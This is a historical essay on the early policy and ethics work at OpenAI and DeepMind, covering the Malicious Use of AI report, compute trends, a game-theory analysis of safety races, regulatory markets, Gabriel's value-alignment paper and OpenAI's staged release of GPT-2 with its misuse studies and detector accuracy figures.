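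Cullen O'Keefe joined OpenAI in August 2019, three months after graduating from Harvard Law School. In an online question session, *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA* (O'Keefe, 2020), he wrote that he had interned at the Future of Humanity Institute in the summer of 2018. He called this a considerable career risk, because law students normally spend that summer at the firm that will later employ them. He also thought he had been lucky, since far more people wanted to enter the field than its experienced researchers could supervise.

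Two of these four researchers had worked at the Oxford institute directed by Nick Bostrom, one of DeepMind's Fellows. Another of the institute's researchers wrote the policy section of Clark's newsletter. The field was small enough that the two laboratories drew on some of the same people and ideas.

Clark had become Policy Director by February 2019. That April, *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), a set of slides by one of the laboratory's safety researchers, showed policy as a division of OpenAI alongside capability and safety. At an event in September, Ashley Pilipiszyn of OpenAI described the same three "buckets" of research and said OpenAI had about 100 staff, according to Girl Geek X's *OpenAI Lightning Talks and Panel* (2019). At least five of those staff worked on policy, counting Clark and the four researchers.

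### Daily work and hiring criteria

O'Keefe divided the team's work into internal advocacy to help OpenAI meet its policy goals, research for readers outside the company, and public and private advocacy to governments and industry. In his first months he had mostly done the first two. He spent much of his time reading academic literature, drafting papers and asking colleagues for comments. He also met technical staff to look for unusual cases that existing law might not handle well in AI developers' relations with competitors, governments and customers.

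OpenAI's Charter includes a promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. Rival companies that agree to stop competing may break competition law, even when their purpose is safety. When asked what he would tell the US president about AI, O'Keefe suggested explicit antitrust leniency for companies that cooperate on AI safety. He did not mention the Charter in that answer, but such leniency would make the Charter's promise easier to keep.

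At the September 2019 event, an audience member asked Askell what the team did besides writing papers. She replied that, internally, it made sure OpenAI's projects were in line with the Charter and thought through decisions such as the release of GPT-2. She said its external work included writing papers, informing policymakers and attracting people to the field. She thought it healthy for a company to have a team that could take up employees' ethical concerns, so that no one had to raise them alone. Like Legassick and Harding at DeepMind, she did not mention any power to stop a project.

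Askell regarded policy, ethics and governance as overlapping. Asking what it means for an AI system to be fair is ethics research, for example, but researchers also need an answer before they can recommend a rule. DeepMind's unit also combined ethics and policy. In his slides, Irving gave OpenAI's policy staff the more strategic task of making the wider world "friendly to safety". They were to encourage trust between laboratories and between governments, try to prevent hostile races, and plan what OpenAI would do with an AGI once it had built one.

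In a statement that O'Keefe also passed on, Clark said he looked for hires with an "idiosyncratic specialism" and a demonstrable interest in the technical side of AI. The team's specialisms included the long-term ethics of very powerful AI, the geopolitics of computing power, how AI models represent different groups, and testing systems from an attacker's point of view. Clark was as willing to hire someone with industry experience and no degree as someone with a PhD. But he called technical familiarity a prerequisite, because policy staff often worked within technical teams, as they had on GPT-2 throughout 2019.

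The four researchers' profiles list no computer science degrees, so they must have acquired much of this knowledge in other ways. O'Keefe studied machine learning on the days OpenAI set aside for learning. He wished he knew more and doubted he would ever know enough, because the field moved faster than he could follow.

### The case for policy researchers inside a laboratory

Clark gave his reasons for this approach in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*, recorded in February 2019 on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2. He said companies traditionally employ a lobbyist or former politician who understands government and consults a technical expert back at the office. Under this arrangement, he argued, the expert never learns how governments make decisions, and the lobbyist never properly understands the technology or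 where it is heading.

Clark called himself a "translator" and spent perhaps half his time talking to policymakers and others about the current technology and where it might go over the next four to five years. Policymakers planned over similar periods, he said, but rarely heard a coherent technical account of what was coming. Brundage and Askell supplied many of the underlying ideas and sometimes met policymakers themselves. Brundage said it could be useful, for example, to explain that AI systems, whatever their particular abilities, are easy to copy once trained and work much faster than people. Both facts affect how much harm a system could do after release.

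Clark also wanted to talk to armed forces. He argued that if the United States and China one day built swarms of autonomous drones, AI researchers would want both countries to adopt certain safety measures, but generals might ignore people who had always treated them as adversaries. He acknowledged that such conversations could reveal dangerous information.

In September 2019, Askell argued that competing to be first may lead AI companies to spend too little on safety. She compared them to bakers in a contest, who concentrate on quality when there is no time limit but start to cut corners if the first to finish gets extra points. In other industries, four things counter this pressure: the ethics of the people involved, regulation, liability law and customers' preference for safe products. She was optimistic about the first because she had found engineers more ethically engaged than she had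 expected. The other three worked less well for AI because regulators struggled to keep up with the research, courts might not know whom to hold liable when a biased system refused someone a loan, and customers could not judge a system's safety.

Many industries become safer only after products injure people, the injured sue, and regulators step in. Askell thought this process would work badly for AI. In principle, almost every bank in the country could adopt a new lending system the day after its release, and it may be impossible to trace a flood of misinformation back to the model that produced it. She hoped policy research could identify such problems earlier and narrow the gap between what developers and outsiders know. O'Keefe also had a practical reason for working with industry, as he found companies quicker to act and easier to persuade than governments.

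Clark acts as a translator between OpenAI and policymakers, but OpenAI pays him, which gives him a conflict of interest. Policymakers need his help because they don't understand the technology well, so it is also hard for them to notice what he leaves out. He can describe the next four to five years because he works where people are building the systems, but OpenAI decides how much of that he may reveal. He could be honest and still give a one-sided picture, for instance by favouring voluntary norms over laws that would bind OpenAI. A conventional lobbyist has the same conflict of interest, but a legislator is more likely to be on guard against someone with that title.

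The team responded mainly by pointing to its openness. Askell said OpenAI was telling people that it was withholding GPT-2, and why, so that anyone who disagreed could see how it had reached the decision. Clark compared OpenAI to a lawn mower company that opens its publicity by admitting that its mower leaks a little oil. OpenAI's disclosure is some evidence of candour, since few companies publicise their products' faults, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because warning that a language model is too capable to release also advertises the model.

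Brundage came to accept part of the objection. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he had tried to be impartial but had surely been biased to some extent, and that the debate needed more people independent of industry. The suspicion continued after the original team was gone. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026) reports that many readers questioned OpenAI's motives when it published a paper of policy proposals in April 2026.

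Clark had told a congressional subcommittee in 2018 that, however well-meaning he and the other witnesses were, its members could best be sure of a correct view of AI by learning about it themselves. As a partial remedy, he suggested they consider reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced more than 700 reports for the government before it closed in 1995. With its own experts, Congress could have checked what the translators told it.

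## What the two teams published

In April 2018, Jack Clark told Congress that AI methods have both good and bad uses, which was the main point of a report he had helped write two months earlier. OpenAI's staff later published papers about computing power, competition between AI companies and new forms of regulation. DeepMind's Ethics and Society unit put its name mostly to public discussions that other organisations ran. DeepMind's first major philosophical paper on AI came out in January 2020.

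### Malicious uses of AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examines how people might deliberately use AI to harm others and how to prevent it. It covers only technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. The report grew out of a February 2017 workshop at Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism.

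"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) had 26 authors, listed in order of contribution. Three worked at OpenAI. Jack Clark was listed third, Michael Page 23rd and Dario Amodei last. The lead author, Miles Brundage, was still at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and joined OpenAI's policy team later that year. The report is therefore better evidence of the ideas OpenAI's team started with than of the team's own output.

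"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" begins with features of AI that matter for security. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and copying it multiplies the work it can do. It may outperform people, and it lets an attacker stay anonymous and far from the victim. New methods spread quickly because researchers publish them. AI systems also have weaknesses that people lack, such as misreading a stop sign after someone changes a few pixels in the image. The paper concludes from these features that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and make the typical attack more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

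Their clearest example was email fraud. In ordinary phishing, a criminal sends the same message to thousands of people and fools very few. Spear phishing works more often because the criminal studies one person and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. But this takes skilled labour, so criminals have to choose between reaching many people and fooling a large share of them. If software did the research and writing, they would no longer have to choose. More criminals could carry out such attacks, perhaps including those who don't speak the victim's language, and they could target people who were previously not worth the effort.

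"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" divides the threats into digital, physical and political security. Digital security covers spear phishing and automated hacking. Physical security covers attacks with drones, self-driving cars and other machines. In one invented scenario, a cleaning robot joins identical robots at a ministry, sweeps corridors until it recognises the finance minister, and explodes. Political security covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and fake video. The paper expresses most concern about authoritarian states, which could use AI to monitor people more cheaply, but also describes a threat to public debate in democracies. Once convincing fake videos are common, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a forgery.

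The authors offered these scenarios as illustrations and gave no probabilities for them. The argument about phishing is stronger because it assumes only that a known crime becomes cheaper to commit. But defenders can use AI too, as they already did in spam filters, and the authors left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run. They expected protecting people from manipulation to be harder than protecting computers from hacking.

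Brundage and colleagues recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that AI researchers let the risk of misuse influence what they study. They also wanted the field to bring more kinds of people into the discussion and to borrow methods from computer security, such as "red teaming", in which experts attack a system to find its flaws.

Their most controversial subject was openness. AI researchers usually published their findings, often with code, and the authors asked whether some results should stay private or come out later. They listed several options for further study:

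- Risk assessment before publication in areas of special concern.
- Central access, in which customers use a system through its maker's online service and never receive the system itself.
- Sharing some results only with organisations that have good security and follow ethical norms.

The paper pointed to computer security, where researchers who find a serious flaw often tell the software's maker first and publish after the maker has had time to fix it. The comparison only partly fits AI, because nobody can fix people's tendency to believe a convincing fake the way a company can fix its software. It is therefore less clear when publication would become safe.

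"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) warned that a company could use fear of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and asked anyone who withheld research to give their reasons publicly. It said that withholding code would probably not stop well-funded attackers, who could steal it, but that a combination of measures could reduce the risk from less capable ones. A year later, two of its authors, Clark and Brundage, faced the choice of whether to withhold GPT-2 at OpenAI.

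### Measuring the growth of computing power

How soon such threats arrive depends partly on how fast AI improves. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) measured one cause of improvement, the computing power used to train the largest AI systems. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) credits the analysis to Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They thanked Clark and Page for help, so policy staff contributed to a mainly technical study.

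"Compute" means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a single model. Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations where a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the days of training, assuming the chips ran at about a third of full speed. For AlexNet, an image recognition system from 2012, the two methods gave nearly the same result. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, compute grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling about every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, the usual pace for computer chips, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

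The analysis was useful to policy staff because compute is much easier to measure than progress in algorithms or data. A month earlier, Clark had asked Congress to fund more measurement of AI and more university research. The analysis was one such measurement, and in a later addendum OpenAI used it to argue for more academic funding, since some research was becoming too expensive for universities. OpenAI also argued in the original post that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start work on safety and malicious use.

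The trend covered only well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time, and more compute does not always make a better system. It was also unclear how long the growth could last. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) took up that question two months later. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars. Without cheaper chips, tenfold yearly growth would raise that cost to a trillion dollars, the world's yearly hardware budget, within about six years. Growth did slow somewhat, with a doubling time closer to six months from 2012 to 2022. Georgetown researchers later built on OpenAI's figures in a policy report also titled *AI and Compute*.

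### Competition between AI companies

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) addresses the danger that companies racing each other would neglect safety. Brundage and colleagues had left this danger out of their 2018 report. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and her two co-authors all gave OpenAI as their affiliation.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development", a 2019 OpenAI paper, called development responsible if it kept the risk of harm at a level most people would tolerate, based on evidence most people would accept. This requires testing a system, studying its social effects, and being willing to delay or abandon it. All of this takes money and time, and a slower company may lose its lead.

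Customers, courts and regulators push most companies to make safe products. In her September 2019 talk, Askell explained why these pressures are weaker for AI, for instance because customers cannot judge a system's safety. In the paper, Askell and colleagues gave further reasons:

- Even a system's developers may misjudge how safe it is, and many harms fall on people who aren't customers. When a court buys a biased tool for deciding who stays in jail before trial, the defendants suffer, not the court.
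- A disaster could cost more than a company can pay in damages. Once a company stands to lose everything it owns, a still larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Future generations cannot sue at all.
- Bad rules can discourage innovation or even increase risk. Companies can move to countries with looser rules, and AI systems can cause damage faster than people can react, as automated trading has done in stock markets.

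Competition makes these problems worse. Suppose several companies are racing to build the same kind of system, and the winner gains the most. If one cuts back on testing to move faster, the others have a reason to cut back too, because they are falling behind. Once all have done so, they are in roughly the same order as before, but their systems are more dangerous. This is a collective action problem, because everyone would be better off cooperating, but each company expects to do better by not cooperating.

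Drug companies also gain by being early, yet they don't usually rush unsafe drugs to market. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulation, lawsuits and market pressure already make unsafe drugs very costly to sell. The danger of such a race in AI therefore depends on how weak those pressures are on AI companies.

They analysed the problem as a game between two companies that can each develop carefully or rush. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with Company A's first in each pair.

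| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A rushes** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by rushing and 6 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 0 by being careful. A does better by rushing either way, and so does B, so both rush and get 2 each, when they could have had 6 each by being careful.

More generally, let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will be careful. A should be careful if

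p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where A receives a if both are careful, b if only A is careful, c if only A rushes, and d if both rush. With the numbers above, this becomes 6p > 6p + 2, which is never true.

Askell and colleagues identified five factors that generally make cooperation likelier. The next table changes them one at a time in the same example.

| Factor | Change | A should be careful if |
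|---|---|---|
| High trust: A is more confident that B will be careful | p rises | never |
| Shared upside: both gain more from being careful | a rises from 6 to 9 | p is above 2/3 |
| Low exposure: being careful alone costs less | b rises from 0 to 3 | p is below 1/3 |
| Low advantage: rushing alone pays less | c falls from 8 to 5 | p is above 2/3 |
| Shared downside: it is worse if both rush | d falls from 2 to −1 | p is below 1/3 |

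More trust alone doesn't change company A's best choice here, because A does better by rushing even if company B is certain to be careful. But if A's payoff for rushing alone falls from 8 to 5, A should be careful if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If B's payoffs change in the same way, the companies may both end up being careful or both end up rushing, depending on what they expect of each other.

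In this example, low exposure and shared downside give A a reason to be careful if B rushes, but A still gains by rushing if B is careful. More trust in B would therefore make A less careful. Askell and colleagues noted in footnotes that trust can have this effect in some games.

Many policies change more than one payoff. A fine of 3 for any company that rushes would reduce c from 8 to 5 and d from 2 to −1, and A would then do better to be careful whatever B did. This fits Askell and colleagues' view that regulation and liability work by making rushing less attractive, whether one company rushes or both do. In practice, nobody knows the real payoffs, and a regulator may not be able to tell which company rushed.

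The paper acknowledged that its game was too simple. In practice, care is a matter of degree, a company may neglect safety without meaning to, and rivals can misunderstand each other. But companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward a careful rival or retaliate against a reckless one, which makes cooperation easier than in a single game.

Askell and colleagues suggested four strategies. Companies and others could correct false beliefs, such as that rivals' interests conflict more than they do. Companies could research safety together, within the limits of competition law. They could open their work to more scrutiny, for instance by explaining release decisions or paying outsiders to find flaws. Finally, governments, customers and donors could reward high standards and penalise low ones.

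The paper's examples from other industries suggest that voluntary cooperation works better with government support. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants and share good practice through an industry institute. The chemical industry had a similar programme, Responsible Care, which experts generally considered less successful. Askell and colleagues thought the nuclear scheme might work better because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties.

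The argument assumes that AI companies would prefer a safer outcome, and Askell and colleagues believed that many would. But if a company loses little when outsiders are harmed, it may not mind if everyone rushes, and better cooperation with its rivals won't protect the public. The argument also assumes that being first is valuable, which they acknowledged is often untrue in other industries. They described their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios and did not test the argument with data from AI companies.

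### A market for regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed strengthening regulation by having governments set its goals and let licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. They finished the paper around the end of 2019.

For self-driving cars, a government might set a maximum accident rate and license several private regulators. Every car company would have to hire one, but could choose which one and switch between them. A private regulator might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving. The government would check accident rates and could revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients had too many crashes.

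Clark and Hadfield wanted to attract private money and engineers to designing regulation. They noted that Alphabet spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's budget was about $6 billion. They called such data coarse, and neither figure measures spending on regulation.

The obvious risk is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield replied that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, because any that missed the government's targets would lose their licences. This could work for car accidents, which are common enough to count, but it would work less well for a rare catastrophe, because a regulator could have a perfect record until the first one happened.

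Clark and Hadfield discussed the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as failures of mixed public and private oversight. They found more hopeful examples in medical devices and British legal services. They acknowledged that two or three AI developers might be too few to support competing regulators, which is a serious limitation for the most advanced systems.

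They suggested that OpenAI's own "AI safety/policy team" could become a start-up in this market. Its staff would understand the technology but might end up regulating their former employer. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) developed the proposal further, with more emphasis on the knowledge of people who work in regulated industries.

### What Ethics and Society issued

DeepMind had promised to publish all of the unit's research. By the end of 2019, most of the work that carried the unit's name was public engagement run by other organizations: the Royal Society's lectures, Involve's roundtables, and the RSA's citizens' jury and two reports.

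The jury was the most substantial of these projects. The RSA published the jury's findings in 2019 in *Democratising decisions about technology*. According to the RSA's press release, 60% of people opposed automated decision systems in recruitment and criminal justice. The RSA concluded that public engagement could "improve these numbers significantly" and that consulting citizens early might prevent a backlash.

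That conclusion shows a tension in such work, because public discussion can help a company either learn which uses of AI people reject or win acceptance for those uses. The RSA wanted citizens to have influence before anyone made final decisions, and it cited Ireland's debate on abortion as a model. But people who learn more about automated hiring may dislike it more, and an organisation that treats opposition as a number to reduce could overlook that result.

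The jury fitted the unit's theme of governance and accountability. The unit had no comparable public project on economic impact, another of its six themes. Its researchers may have published more than the papers that name the unit, because a researcher's paper could list only DeepMind as the author's employer, as Iason Gabriel's did.

### Gabriel on values and alignment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, asked what people should want AI systems to do and who should decide. The paper was an example of the research on AI morality and values that Ethics and Society had announced in 2017. Gabriel posted it online in January 2020, and the journal *Minds and Machines* published it that October. His references include web pages he consulted in May 2019, so he was working on the paper well before the end of that year.

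Gabriel first questioned whether engineers can solve the technical problem now and let others choose the values later. Many AI systems learn by maximising a numerical reward. This method resembles utilitarianism, the theory that the right action produces the most happiness overall. Rights fit the method less easily, because they forbid some actions however much good they would do. For example, a system that maximised welfare might frame an innocent person to prevent a riot. Engineers can add constraints, but they must specify them fully in advance, and the system may follow them only approximately. He therefore thought that technical methods might affect which values a system can adopt.

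Engineers can't avoid choosing a system's values by having it learn them from people. They would still have to decide whose behaviour it should copy, and how people behave doesn't show how they ought to behave.

Gabriel then compared six possible goals for an AI system that serves one person:

- Instructions: it does what the person says. It may take them too literally, like the magic that turned everything King Midas touched to gold.
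- Expressed intentions: it does what the person means. But people can intend something foolish or harmful.
- Revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour suggests they prefer. But many different preferences can explain the same behaviour, and addicts choose things that hurt them. People with few opportunities may also have learned to want too little.
- Informed preferences: it does what the person would want if rational and well informed. A rational, well-informed person can still want to hurt someone.
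- Interests: it does what is objectively best for the person. But theft can be in someone's interest.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the person or society defines it.

He favoured the last because moral principles can combine the others. A principle might require a system to follow a person's wishes unless that would harm someone else. His main argument was that even if philosophers found the true moral theory, they could not convince everyone of it, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on those who disagreed. He concluded that the task was to find principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

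Gabriel considered three ways to find principles. One is to look for those that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights. He noted that a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines had found broad agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what the principles meant, companies had written the largest share, and Africa and South and Central America had little representation.

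Another way is to use John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thought people in that position would want AI to be safe and under some human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. The last option is to combine people's views by voting or public discussion. He acknowledged that, according to mathematical results, every method of combining individual rankings breaks some reasonable condition, and that someone has to decide who gets to vote.

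One could object that fairness is a disputed moral idea, since Gabriel's approach starts from the belief that people are free and equal, which some societies reject. He could reply that imposing one complete moral theory would be worse, and that human rights have support in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions. His argument still leaves developers much to decide, because he compares ways of choosing principles without settling on one.

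The paper led to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), in which Gabriel and Ghazavi argued that researchers had focused on systems serving one person and needed to think more about society as a whole. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also drew on the 2021 paper.

### Comparing the two records

OpenAI's policy staff published more. Besides the papers above, Amanda Askell co-wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* with a technical colleague, and several staff members worked on *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, about GPT-2. But a count of papers exaggerates the difference, because the malicious use report had mostly outside authors and technical staff led the study of compute.

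The two teams also differed in subject and audience. OpenAI's papers, written for policymakers and other AI developers, dealt mostly with misuse, competition and regulation. DeepMind's unit funded work on accountability and public attitudes, aimed at citizens and the organisations that make decisions about them. Gabriel wrote for philosophers and AI researchers. The distinction between short-term and long-term risks explains less of this difference than it might seem to. Brundage told 80,000 Hours in 2019 that people made far too much of that distinction, since both kinds of problem raise similar questions about publication, government and cooperation. Gabriel discussed both biased parole software and systems far more powerful than those of his time.

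A list of publications leaves out much of what both teams did, such as the OpenAI team's internal advice and Clark's conversations with policymakers. Clark told 80,000 Hours that congressional staff kept asking for more to read about AI, and he tried to meet that need with his newsletter. DeepMind published no record of the advice its ethicists gave its AI researchers.

Some of this work appears in acknowledgements. Gabriel thanked Sean Legassick, who co-led Ethics and Society, and three of the unit's Fellows: Nick Bostrom, James Manyika and Diane Coyle. The Fellows therefore commented on at least some research, as DeepMind had said they would. Gabriel also thanked Brundage and Hadfield, so people from the two laboratories read each other's drafts. But acknowledgements record help with papers, not advice about products, and an ethicist who persuaded colleagues to drop a project might have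 left no published record of it.

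## The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and withheld the full version because it feared people would misuse it. It published a small version that day and three larger ones over the next nine months, ending with the full model in November. Policy and technical staff wrote the announcements together. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied the unreleased versions, critics attacked the decision to withhold the full model, and students rebuilt it. As a result, the release is much better documented than anything DeepMind's Ethics and Society unit advised on, though most of the public record comes from OpenAI.

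### What OpenAI withheld

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, and it writes articles by adding each predicted word to the text and repeating the process. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It found the pages through links that Reddit users had shared and others had voted up. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT.

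OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 could answer questions, summarise and translate to some extent without being trained for those tasks. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. When GPT-2 wrote about familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, but it did worse on technical subjects. It sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly or described fires burning under water.

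OpenAI listed four likely misuses: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. It had already tried something close to the last two by fine-tuning GPT-2 (training it further on a specialised collection of text) to write Amazon reviews that matched a chosen star rating. The underlying worry, which Brundage, Clark and their co-authors had raised in their 2018 report on malicious uses, was that software would make deception easy enough to carry out on a large scale.

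On the day of the announcement, OpenAI published a technical paper, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It cited the statement in its Charter that OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early example of this.

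OpenAI also wanted to start a debate about publication norms (shared expectations about what AI researchers publish, withhold or delay because of possible harm). It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped the decision would limit how many could do so at first and give the field time for discussion. It promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, but did not promise to publish anything more.

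### Four releases

In May 2019, OpenAI announced a staged release. It would publish the versions in order of size, with time between them to study the effects, while sharing the larger ones privately with selected researchers. The table uses OpenAI's corrected parameter counts, since its early posts gave the first three as 117, 345 and 762 million.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's main reasons |
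|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The larger versions could produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, and the field needed time to discuss publication |
| May | 355 million | The risk was much lower than for the full model, and many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI and its partners had studied misuse and benefits since the earlier releases |
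| November | 1.5 billion | The full model would help research on detection, seemed only slightly more convincing than the last version, and would complete the test of staged release |

In May, OpenAI said it had considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each version, how much human work this took, and how soon others might publish a similar model. It had also considered demand for good uses, signs of actual misuse and the views of experts. But it did not say how much each factor counted or what result would have stopped the release, so an outsider could not have predicted the decision from the evidence.

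The August release was harder to justify from the findings OpenAI announced with it. OpenAI reported that readers found synthetic text convincing and that software struggled to detect it. It also said that its reader studies had made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it still published the 774-million-parameter version. It planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or misuse of the new version could change that.

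By November, other developers had published larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 protected the public less than before. OpenAI said it still kept to its plan because it wanted to give future developers a complete example of a staged release.

### Evidence of misuse

OpenAI's staff monitored public online forums for signs of misuse. They described the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which OpenAI published in August and updated in November. Some people had discussed misusing GPT-2, but such discussion had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. The staff thought press coverage had prompted much of the discussion. In its November announcement, OpenAI said it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code for this and no actual cases.

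The monitoring is better evidence about amateurs than about capable attackers. A government's propaganda office would not discuss its plans on a public forum, and convincing fake posts are hard to recognize. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. For most of the period, the monitoring also covered only the smaller versions, because the public did not have the full model.

Researchers at four institutions studied what people could do with the larger versions. OpenAI gave them access under a non-commercial legal agreement, and published the agreement so that other organisations could reuse it. The partners divided the subjects as follows:

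- Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to disinformation that language models write.
- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies, through its centre on terrorism and extremism, studied how terrorists and extremists could use GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias in the model.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still work after someone has fine-tuned GPT-2 on a specialised subject.

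The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on writing from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each. This showed that extremists with the model and some skill could do the same, but not that any group wanted to or that the propaganda would persuade anyone. Detectors performed poorly on the synthetic propaganda, but they could still give an expert looking at many posts together reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody was generating text by machine.

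At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed news articles written by GPT-2. In one group, 72% of readers judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had generated the samples and chosen which ones to show, as someone running a disinformation campaign would, so the 72% measures what a person can do with GPT-2 rather than the quality of its average article. OpenAI's announcement gave the figure for only this group, and others may have been less trusting.

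Researchers at Cornell later asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI became more inclined to release the full model because it scored only 0.19 higher than the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public.

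That reasoning is sensible for a single release, but it would be risky as a general rule. If a laboratory compares each model only with the last one it published, small increases can add up to a large one without any single increase seeming big enough to justify withholding a model. The full model's credibility score was 0.84 higher than that of the version OpenAI had released in May. Credibility scores also don't measure the effort needed to produce an article. A model that needs fewer attempts to produce a usable article would help a propagandist even if readers found its best articles no more believable.

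### Why 95% accuracy was too low

Publishing GPT-2 would be less risky if websites could recognise and remove its text. OpenAI began with a simple detector that looked at how often single words and pairs of words appeared, and learned which were typical of GPT-2. Its accuracy depended on the size of the model and how the model chose its words. GPT-2 could either pick any word, with likelier words coming up more often, or pick only from the 40 likeliest, which made its text more predictable. The table shows how accurately the detector told GPT-2's text from real web pages, where guessing would be right half the time.

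| Parameters | Any word | 40 likeliest words |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 88% | 97% |
| 355 million | 89% | 95% |
| 774 million | 77% | 94% |
| 1.5 billion | 74% | 93% |

Staff also tried using GPT-2 itself as a detector, without training it for the task. It classified 83% to 85% of texts correctly when the full model had chosen each word from the 40 most likely, which was less accurate than counting words. Staff built OpenAI's best detector by further training RoBERTa, a Facebook language model, to distinguish the full GPT-2's writing from web pages. It detected about 95% of the full model's text, and was more reliable when its training included text from larger models and text produced with several methods of choosing words.

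OpenAI thought 95% accuracy was too low for a detector working alone, because most text on a typical website comes from people. If 1% of a million texts were synthetic, a detector that was 95% accurate on both synthetic and human text would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic texts, but it would also wrongly flag 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones. If a website deleted all 59,000 flagged texts, only about 16% of what it removed would be synthetic.

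In general, if s is the share of texts that are synthetic, d the share of synthetic texts that the detector catches, and f the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged texts that are synthetic = (s × d) / (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

The next table keeps s at 1% and changes the error rates.

| Both error rates | Synthetic texts caught | Human texts flagged | Share of flagged texts that are synthetic |
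|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

OpenAI estimated in August that a working detector would need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate. Even this might not be enough when synthetic text is rare. If only 1 text in 1,000 is synthetic, half of the texts flagged by a detector with a 0.1% error rate are human-written.

Forgers can also adapt by fine-tuning the model, changing how it selects words, or discarding any text that a detector recognises. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its own detector made this last method easier, but judged that researchers needed the tool. It recommended combining detectors with human judgement and information about a text's origin, such as the account that posted it.

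### The objections

The day after the announcement, the research group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which made a case for releasing the model and questioned OpenAI's argument about abuse "at scale". Its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released it, but thought the case for release had received little careful attention.

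The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, objected that OpenAI had raised an alarm without supporting it. OpenAI had listed possible harms but published no rigorous assessment of them. It had also let a few journalists try the full model before academics could, and one of the resulting articles had a headline about bracing for the robot apocalypse. Without the model, independent researchers could not check the danger or look for ways to reduce it.

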